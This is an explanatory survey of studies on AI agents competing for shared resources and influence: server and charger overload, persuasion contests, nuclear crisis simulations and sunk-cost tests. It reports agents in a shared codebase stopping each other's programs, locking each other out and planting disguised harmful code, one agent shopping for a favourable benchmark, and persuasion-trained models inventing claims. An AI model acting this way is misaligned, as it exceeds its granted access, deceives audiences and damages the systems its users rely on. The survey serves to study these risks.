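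Mori and Johnson warn that the runs differed not only in model size but also in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness, so it is too early to blame size. Personality alone had a large effect. In groups of three larger models with one place, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

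Part of the overload could come from the scoring. When three agents each try with probability p for one place, the expected number who score is 3p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where the system overloads half the time, while p = ⅓ would cut overload to 25.9 per cent. Agents that seek points should therefore overload the system more than its owner would like. But the scoring can't explain the result for four agents and two places, because a fair coin also maximises expected points there.

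A low overload rate can hide the fact that some agents rarely get access. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents by behaviour and found that about a quarter tried to get access in only 20 per cent of rounds. Their longest spell without access averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got none in 100 rounds. Nearly half of all agents tried in about 85 per cent of rounds but also rarely succeeded, because the system was so often full.

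### Recovered capacity that agents leave idle

Groups can also waste capacity by failing to use it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered with room for six jobs, but the agents' status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

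The agents first had to discover that A could recover. In a controlled version, code made every agent use B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. With only the rules or a reminder of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With a more detailed status report and 69 extra words explaining that A could recover, Luna chose A 58.3 per cent of the time and Haiku 99.3 per cent. Both changes mattered, since the same 69 words had almost no effect with the compact report.

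A group that found the capacity did not necessarily use it well. In the final round, nine jobs were left, and the two servers could process eight. Ezaki and colleagues showed the agents a record of one successful request at server A. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 then sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, where only six could succeed, and left B idle. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead crowded the smaller server, B, and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

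If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of getting a place there and is certain of one at B, so everyone choosing A was not even in each agent's own interest. Nine agents choosing independently could complete 7.40 jobs on average if each picked A with a probability of about 0.74. None of the five models reached that average after seeing the record, though the record was not always harmful. It raised Sol's completed jobs from 2.12 to 6.00 and made little difference to Luna and Haiku, many of whose agents were already trying A.

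How much a crowd at A costs depends on demand, capacity and time. With n jobs, capacities a and b, and h rounds left, sending everyone to A loses

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

jobs that the group could have completed. This is 8 − 6 = 2 in the test above. With only six jobs, or a second round before the deadline, it is zero, and both Luna and Haiku then lost nothing. These results fit alongside the two charging studies: too many agents can choose the same server while the system as a whole has room to spare.

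### Why similar agents move together

Two agents that run the same model and read the same prompt have the same probability of making each choice. If one choice has a probability close to 1, both agents will almost certainly make it, without communicating or copying each other. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance" for this reason. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for a new code branch. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and run on different models.

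Shared information can also make similar agents change their choices together. In a version of the server test with no failure, all 16 Luna agents first chose A, which accepted six and rejected ten. The rejected agents saw a report of the crowd at A and all moved to B, which could take two. The remaining eight then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Without the report, most rejected agents simply tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

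Mori and Johnson give the effect on total demand. If N agents each try with probability p, and any two of their choices have correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If seven cars each try with probability 2/7, the variance in the number that try is 1.43 when they act independently and 10 when they all make the same choice. Mori and Johnson infer that correlation makes overload more likely, but this depends on the number of agents and places. With two stations, seven perfectly correlated cars would cause overload in 29 per cent of rounds, slightly less often than the 32 per cent for independent cars. However, all seven would arrive at once in those rounds, and the stations would be empty in the others. For four agents and two places, perfect correlation raises the overload rate from 31 to 50 per cent.

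Correlation alone cannot produce the 72.5 per cent overload rate that Mori and Johnson measured in larger models. An overloaded round has at least three requests, so the agents must have averaged at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, requests per round, which is more than the two places available.

The form in which agents receive shared information can also affect whether they synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and had them move forwards, move back or stay put after reading the others' relative positions. Groups of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries but not when given histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse pattern at the stronger of two coupling levels.

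The server study most clearly tests whether identical inputs cause the crowding. Ezaki and colleagues added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts. With different numbers instead of a common one, jobs completed rose from 5.12 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.50 to 7.25 for Gemini, although the overall share of requests going to A barely changed.

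The remedy did not work for every model. Luna improved only slightly, and Haiku kept sending every request to A, even when told that nine agents were competing. Haiku spread its requests only when a rule used the numbers to direct some agents to B. When the rule assigned every agent a server, the group completed 7.46 jobs. It fell short of eight because the random draws did not always send the right number of agents to each server.

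## Competition for influence

Agents that compete for sales, votes, attention or a decision-maker's approval have no natural stopping point, because each is trying to get a larger share than its rival. For example, the number of messages one agent needs to send depends on how many its rival sends. By contrast, a job in a queue needs only one slot, and an electric car with a full battery no longer needs a charger.

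### When both agents double their messages

Suppose the two companies also sell to the same 1,000 customers, and each company's agent sends them ten messages a day. If agent A sends *a* messages and agent B sends *b*, A gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the customers' attention. This is the rule of the Tullock contest, with messages in place of fees. Each agent starts with half the attention. If A doubles its messages to 20, its share rises to two thirds. B then doubles its messages too, and both shares return to half.

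Each reader now receives 40 messages a day instead of 20. At 15 seconds a message, reading them takes ten minutes instead of five, which adds about 83 hours a day across the 1,000 readers. Neither company pays for this time, so an agent that looks only at its own company's costs will ignore it.

Cheaper text makes the problem worse, just as cheaper requests add to the load on a server. For a prize worth 100 credits the two agents still spend 50 between them, so at c credits a message they send 50/c messages. If reading one message costs the audience r credits' worth of time, the audience's total cost is

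50r/c.

With c = 0.01 and r = 0.02, the audience's cost is 100 credits, equal to the prize. Halving the price of a message doubles that cost to 200 credits. Dissipation stays at 50 per cent because it includes only the contestants' spending.

Readers can protect themselves by ignoring most of what they receive, but the extra messages still crowd out other senders. If a charity also sent ten messages a day, its share of attention would fall from a third to a fifth when the two companies doubled theirs. Reaching people costs money even when text is nearly free. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports an estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which currently scale better. If agents have to pay to reach an audience, the cost may slow the growth in the number of messages.

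### More claims, and then false ones

Language models are already strong persuaders, largely because they can say so much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured people's agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, again relative to a neutral chat.

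The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Both results are consistent with the claims causing the persuasion, but the experiment could not isolate their effect because the limit changed length and speed together.

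An agent that wins by making more claims will eventually run short of true ones. Suppose 20 true and relevant things can be said for a product. An agent that makes 12 claims can stick to those, but one that makes 37 has to repeat itself or make something up at least 17 times. David Rand, who studies persuasion by AI, told Scientific American that a chatbot that has used up its accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive models and prompts tended to produce the least accurate information, although only 19 per cent of claims overall were mostly inaccurate.

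Listeners did little to discourage false claims. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. A rival might have pointed out the false claims, but the study did not test rival persuaders on the same person, since each listener talked to only one persuader at a time.

The effect of a conversation with the AI systems also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An agent that wants to keep its share may therefore have to keep talking, though nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

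### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it more deceptive. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed both models to stay faithful to the source text.

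For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini read both, wrote their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They tested the trained model on new items against its own untrained version, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean no gain.

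GPT-4o checked the messages for harm. In sales it looked for deceptive or unfair practices. In the other two tasks it looked for numbers that did not appear in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
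| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where the model with the largest gain also increased its posts with invented numbers from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. Llama gained readers on the same task while inventing fewer numbers, so winning an audience did not always require deception.

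The evidence from sales is weak. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by 14 per cent, which is only about three more pitches in 1,024. Even without training, the model's rate varied from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent between runs of the same check. In their abstract, El and Zou set the 14 per cent rise beside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from a different training method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent.

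"Disinformation" is also a broad label here. A true figure from another source would count, and one example is a post that gives a death toll of 80 where the article had at least 78. The share of Llama's campaign statements that used populist phrases such as "take back" also rose, from 23 to 25 per cent.

The experiment covers only one step of an escalation, because the opponent never responded. If a rival trained its own copy of the model in the same way, the two would be identical and each would win half the time, as before, so neither would gain anything. Readers would then see invented numbers in 4.79 per cent of both sides' posts. Doubling messages on both sides also burdens readers without benefiting either agent, but here the burden is false information.

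### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience makes it easy to run thousands of trials and see what a model learns when approval is its only goal, but it cannot show how often the model would deceive real customers or voters. The simulated audience included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each member made only one choice, so they could not return a disappointing product or remember who had misled them.

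Some of the effects also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles of age, sex, education, place and income, the models still won more often after training, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose. But election disinformation no longer rose on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

Real people also compared product descriptions and preferred those from the trained Llama in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to the simulated figure of 55.9 per cent. This supports the finding that training made the pitches more attractive, but the participants bought nothing, and the test did not cover elections or social media. Simulated buyers may be more realistic where AI agents do the shopping, because the real audience would then also be a language model.

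### Limits on volume, speakers and truthfulness

A limit of ten messages each would leave the two companies with equal shares and give readers back the five minutes a day they lost when the agents doubled their messages. But an operator could evade a limit on each agent by running several copies, so the platform would have to apply the limit to each operator.

The platform would also have to enforce the limit itself. Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to shorten the AI's messages by putting a target length in its instructions, but the models followed the target only loosely, and the researchers had to reset it every day to bring the average length down to the debaters' level.

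Even under a strict limit on how much they can say, agents can escalate by making stronger claims. El and Zou's models each had a single message, about a paragraph long in the sales and election tasks, and Qwen still learned to invent more numbers.

Limits on who may speak can keep out fake accounts and extra copies, and model suppliers can refuse some uses. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but they found no comparable block for sales or social media. Agents that are allowed to speak still have the same reason to outdo one another. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

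Requiring agents to be truthful cuts off the endless supply of invented claims. El and Zou told every model to stay faithful to its source, but instructions alone did not stop the inventions. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive commercial practices, but someone has to notice the deception, and listeners mostly didn't. A platform could run automated checks like those that Hackenburg and colleagues used, which extract each factual claim and search the web for evidence. Such checks would catch a false claim that a watch case is made of silicone more easily than a vague one about "high-quality materials". They would not prevent repetition, so a truthfulness rule also needs a limit on volume.

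Honest agents may be at less of a disadvantage than their operators fear. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in simulated bids often deceived even when the instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission raised the density of deception in GPT-5's messages from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving win rates.

### When rivals inform the audience

Competition can also help an audience, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. If A's product overheats, A's agent may not mention it, but B's agent will. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) credits Milgrom and Roberts (1986) with showing that competition can promote disclosure, and cites later work in which persuaders with opposed interests reveal everything.

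Gentzkow and Kamenica's (2017) theoretical paper *Competition in Persuasion* shows that more competition can either raise or lower the amount of information the audience receives. It also identifies when competition cannot leave the audience worse informed than collusion would. Roughly, each persuader must always be able to add any information the others leave out. Wu and Ye, in a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two rival persuaders speaking in turn revealed more in total than one persuader alone.

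In these models, persuaders choose what to reveal but cannot fake it, and the audience takes in every signal without effort. The models therefore leave out false claims and the effort of reading, the two main problems with an unlimited contest between agents.

In experiments, people judged claims more accurately after AI debates, even though the debaters were allowed to make misleading arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Readers' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. With a single AI advocate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast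 for claims about COVID-19, with accuracy rising from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and falling from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with a single adviser.

The debates run by Carro and colleagues are good evidence that a rival can correct a misleading persuader, but they were tightly limited. Each side had three turns and was told to stay within 100 words per turn, so a reader saw about 600 words at most. One side also always defended the true statement. In a market, both companies' agents may exaggerate, so buyers cannot rely on either to tell the truth about its own product.

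The benefit is also less certain when the audience is another AI system. Among the weaker models that Carro and colleagues used as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent correct after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A company that lets an agent choose between rival sellers therefore can't assume that the agent will choose better after hearing from both.

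## What language-model agents do when their goals conflict

The debaters in these experiments could only argue, but agents that share a computer system can also undo each other's work. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, agents did this even though nobody had told them to compete.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic modelled the experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model each ran on a separate virtual machine. A fourth machine held the Python backend of an online service, the part that users don't see. Each agent had instructions to rewrite this backend in a different language from the others, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. No agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 of these episodes with each model.

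Every model Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents as if they were getting in its way on purpose. The agents guarded their own work, stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and planted harmful code, some of it disguised as another agent's work. The attacks became more aggressive over time. Some ran as automatic loops, like the polling programs in the job-queue experiment.

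The agents paid no fees, but their fighting could damage the service they were all trying to rebuild, unlike in the GPU contest, where the block is still worth 100 credits after the most expensive fight. One agent, running on Claude Mythos Preview, considered taking away the others' access. It noted that this might harm "real colleagues", but that the alternative might be an endless series of redeployments that left the service unusable.

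Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Force means that one agent locked the others out. Passivity means that all but one agent refused to take any further part. Truce means that all the agents agreed on a resolution, either by standing down or by some other method. The remaining episodes were not settled. The models differed sharply:

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not settled, with dozens unresolved after four hours |
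| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours; some truces followed a lockout |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% by truce; some truces followed a lockout |

About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, but agents could still do a good deal of damage before reaching one. In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner.

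Passivity probably uses the fewest resources of the four outcomes because the conflict ends early, as in the dollar-auction equilibrium where one bidder always continues and the other always stops. But the backend then ends up in the language of the most persistent agent, whether or not that language suits the service. When all three agents are copies of one model, chance may largely decide which agent is most persistent.

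### Truces and a tournament

The agents that broke out of the conflict first recognised that the others had incompatible instructions and were not hostile. In many of these episodes, they left one another written messages apologising for their attacks and explaining the conflict. They also removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

A human can easily settle this kind of dispute, because someone presumably owns the backend and can choose its language. But the two companies that want the GPU block have no common superior. Their agents could appeal to the cluster's owner, but the owner collects fees from both agents and may be slow to stop them.

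In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a tournament. They proposed comparing how well the application performed in each language and letting the best version win. This replaced an open-ended fight with a single comparison. In the episode Anthropic describes most fully, the Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the codebase to the Rust agent and kept to the agreement.

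The agents still competed over the choice of test. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". An agent may gain by accepting even a biased test. In the war of attrition with random waiting times, each GPU agent gains nothing on average, because its fees cancel out its winnings. A free tournament that gave it only a 20 per cent chance of winning the block would be worth 20 credits to it.

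But the losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for, under a rule those users had never approved. That may have been sensible, since the codebase could not satisfy all three instructions. If a company's GPU agent did the same, the company might learn in the morning that it had no block because its agent had agreed to a test it was likely to fail.

Anthropic suspects that two abilities explain the difference between models. One is considering how the other agents see the situation and will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. The other is knowing to stop and ask a human when the instructions no longer make sense. The experiment did not vary either ability separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

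Because the three agents were copies of one model, it is also hard to predict what agents from different developers would do. An agent may find it easier to understand a rival that reasons the same way. Similarity can also cause trouble. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. Although the agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time.

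The agents could lock each other out only because they had wide access rights. On the GPU cluster, an agent can raise its own fee but presumably cannot close its rival's account, so it would not be able to use this kind of force. The rates come from a developer's study of its own models, using a task built to make conflict unavoidable. They are better evidence of what these models can do in such a conflict than of how often conflicts occur or how they end in ordinary use.

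### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between models from different developers: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each match, the two players led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six matches, and each model played one against itself. The 21 matches lasted 329 turns in total.

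Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number the models did not see: 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic strike and 1,000 for all-out war. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the match.

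Twelve matches had a deadline that the models knew about, and nine did not. Payne recorded each model's peak escalation level in each match. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to nuclear posturing, and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in every match with a deadline, but in only about one in six of the others. Claude's median peak was around 850 in both kinds of match.

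Escalation also worked for GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended matches against the other models but won six of its eight matches with a deadline. In one 12-turn match, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

A deadline limits how many moves the parties can make, but not how large the last one can be. A side that is behind on the final turn has no later turn to save its strength for, and under Payne's scoring it loses the match if it holds back. The midnight rule gives the GPU agents a similar reason to make one large raise just before the close. But they have more reason for restraint, because an agent that pays more than 100 credits is worse off even if it wins.

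The deadline may not fully explain the jump from 175 to 900. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival, while the open-ended matches dealt with alliances and shifts in power. He acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

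Escalation also depended on the opponent. In the alliance scenario, a match between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went above 125, the level of nuclear signalling, in 40 turns, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout.

### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Threats usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents reduced their own escalation level after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

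Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Territory moved towards the more forceful side, so a concession lost more ground than standing still, and it could not bring a settlement. In some scenarios, the leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. A player that wanted to win therefore had little reason to concede, whatever its training.

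Some agents in the codebase experiment gave way. They could end the conflict in ways that Payne's leaders could not, by explaining why they were fighting, proposing a different way to decide, or calling in a human. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and stakes, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Still, the codebase results make it unsafe to conclude from Payne's matches that language models never back down.

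Accidents also pushed some matches further than either side intended. The simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had acted knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning in one match and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one match.

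Twenty-one matches are too few for precise rates, and they cover only three models from 2025, all now out of date. OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6, Anthropic to newer Sonnet models and Google to newer Flash models. The difference between the two kinds of match is still a good reason to test newer agents both with and without a deadline.

### Nuclear choices without a live opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with no opponent, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In half of the scenarios, the models recommended whether a state in a crisis should not escalate, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers in total.

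The models chose a nuclear option in between 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (Zhipu's GLM-4.7) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

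These rates apply to single decisions, and a contest contains many. If an agent chose a nuclear option with a probability of 8 per cent on each of ten turns, independently, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57 per cent.

If a model had a 23 per cent chance of escalating on each turn, and turns were independent, it would have about a 93 per cent chance of escalating at least once in ten turns. These figures are not forecasts, because real turns are not independent and the other side's moves would change the probabilities. But a model that looks restrained in a one-question test could still escalate at some point in a long contest.

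Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear choices by 4.2 percentage points and had its largest effect, 8.3 points, on DeepSeek-V3.2. Alarming language alone may therefore explain little of GPT-5.2's change in behavior in Payne's matches, where it was also losing to an active opponent and running out of time. This inference is tentative because the two studies measured different things.

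The rate depended more on which state was seeking advice than on the added sentences. Averaged over all the models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but a test of an agent in one role still may not predict how it will behave for another operator.

The fixed options left out private talks, conditional offers and requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, most alternatives the models wrote were close to an original option, often with a condition attached.

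At least six of the eight models now have successors: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick. The answers varied so much between runs of the same version that there is little reason to assume a successor would score the same.

### Waiting games and auctions

In nuclear scenarios, models may imitate what people have written about the Cold War. This is less likely in simple games with stated payoffs. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had copies of Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, play a war of attrition. In each round, both players could continue or surrender, and they could message each other.

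The prize was worth 5. The first round cost each player 2, and every later round cost half as much as the one before, so after t rounds each had paid

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 0.5ᵗ).

If neither had surrendered by round 30, the game made both surrender and neither got the prize.

Even before extra training, the players tended to finish early, but in a notable share of games both surrendered, especially near the end. A late double surrender is the worst possible result, because the players have each spent almost 4, or almost 8 together, on a prize worth 5 that neither receives. After Huh and Mohapatra trained the model on the game, double surrenders disappeared, and one player surrendered while the other won.

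Holding out was less reckless than it looks because a player's total cost could never exceed 4, which made winning profitable at any point. After three rounds, a player had paid 3.5 and would pay less than 0.5 more by waiting as long as the game allowed. Waiting was worthwhile if there was at least a one in ten chance that the other player would ever give way. In the GPU version, the cost of waiting doesn't shrink over time, because every minute costs another 10 credits. Gemma's behaviour in this game is therefore weak evidence of whether it would overspend in the GPU version.

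When the software could not interpret a player's reply, it entered "continue" for the player, which Huh and Mohapatra say increased the number of double surrenders in the final round. An agent can thus stay in a contest because of a formatting error. This is a small case of forced persistence, which needs a different remedy from bad judgment.

Conversation did not reliably help either. Huh and Mohapatra also tested the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to be the one who swerves. The players wrote sensible messages about reaching one of the two stable outcomes, where exactly one driver swerves, but often failed to follow through. They reached such an outcome consistently only after training and after another trained model added guidance to their instructions. The GPU agents face the same difficulty whenever both would benefit if one withdrew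 but neither has a reason to be the one that withdraws.

The dollar auction would be a closer match for the GPU contest, but there seems to be no published test of it with current language models, only an early trial with GPT-3.5. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary auctions and found that people tended to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most models that strayed from the theory bid too little. Its main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all long since replaced. The models' caution in ordinary auctions may not carry over to a dollar auction, where an agent that stops bidding forfeits its bid.

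### Do models throw good money after bad?

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Economists call this mistake the sunk-cost fallacy, and psychologists call the wider pattern escalation of commitment. If language models had inherited this pattern from human writing, an agent that had already paid 95 credits for the GPU block might keep paying just to avoid having wasted them.

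*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on an experiment from the 1970s. The model played a finance executive who gave $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. People in the original experiment tended to give a division the most money when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves.

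The model gave the division it had originally chosen an average of $14.41 million after good results but only $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had made the first choice, a failing division got slightly more, $5.18 million. In a second study, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a division that had done badly. It did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

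The results changed in the two remaining studies. Barkett and colleagues report that two copies of the model escalated in 99.2 per cent of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, compared with 46.2 per cent when one had the final say. When a single model played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, it gave that division an average of 68.95 per cent of a $50 million budget.

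The result for pairs needs checking before anyone relies on it. Barkett and colleagues also report that one of the divisions received an average share of 99.2 per cent with equals and 46.2 per cent with a boss. Since the two groups were almost the same size, the overall average should be about 73 per cent, but they give it as 48.7 per cent. The group figures appear to repeat the escalation rates, and it is unclear how the pairs divided the money.

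The study of the vice-president has a different weakness, which is that the character had personal reasons to support the failing division. The character owned stock options tied to it, feared for their job, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. Supporting the division could serve these interests even if the character gave no weight to the past 20 years. The model may have been playing a character with a conflict of interest, and the study did not include a version without one.

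Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated the effect of past spending more cleanly. He gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B the same decision with and without a sentence about an earlier investment, and measured how much more often the model continued with the sentence included. The difference is about 35 percentage points in people, but for the model it was zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three.

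The conditions covered familiar and invented stories, three personalities, and prompts that did or did not say that this was a sunk-cost experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment did not have the kind of effect that naming the Asch conformity experiment had in another test. In that test, the model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer until the prompt named the experiment, and then it did so 83.3 per cent of the time.

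Bose's test was also easy, because the prompt stated outright that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. A model could pass by accepting this, even if it was prone to the fallacy in less obvious cases. An agent in a real contest has to judge its own prospects, and past spending might distort that judgment.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In both, a single model with an ordinary role and clear evidence of failure did not keep investing in the failing option. Barkett and colleagues found escalation when they gave the model personal reasons to continue or a partner to discuss the decision with, and Bose tested neither condition. Bose also cites a 2026 comparison by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 work by Malberg and colleagues in which models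 recommended continuing failing projects once the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The newer evidence favours little or no sunk-cost effect when the prospects are clear.

None of these tests included a rival, and rivals can escalate without committing the sunk-cost fallacy. In the dollar auction, an agent that ignores what it has already paid should still raise if it thinks its rival has at least a 10% chance of stopping. Only an agent that kept raising when it thought the chance was lower would be showing the fallacy.

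## Forced persistence and the real ability to withdraw

An agent may also keep spending resources because it has no way to stop. Researchers have no settled term for this. Barkett and colleagues list "escalation of commitment", "sunk-cost fallacy" and "lock-in" as names for the tendency to stay with a failing course of action. Researchers who study agents that stop use "quitting", "abstaining", "exiting" and "bailing". Nearly all these terms describe a decision, so they don't fit an agent that is unable to stop.

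Withdrawal is an agent's own act of leaving a contest, after which its costs in it stop. Forced persistence is continuing because stopping is unavailable or takes no effect, whatever the agent would choose. An agent can really withdraw only if all of the following are true:

1. Some action open to the agent ends its participation.
2. The agent knows about that action.
3. The action takes effect, so that the costs stop and no restart or replacement copy puts the agent back in.
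4. Leaving costs no more than the prize and what the agent has already spent.

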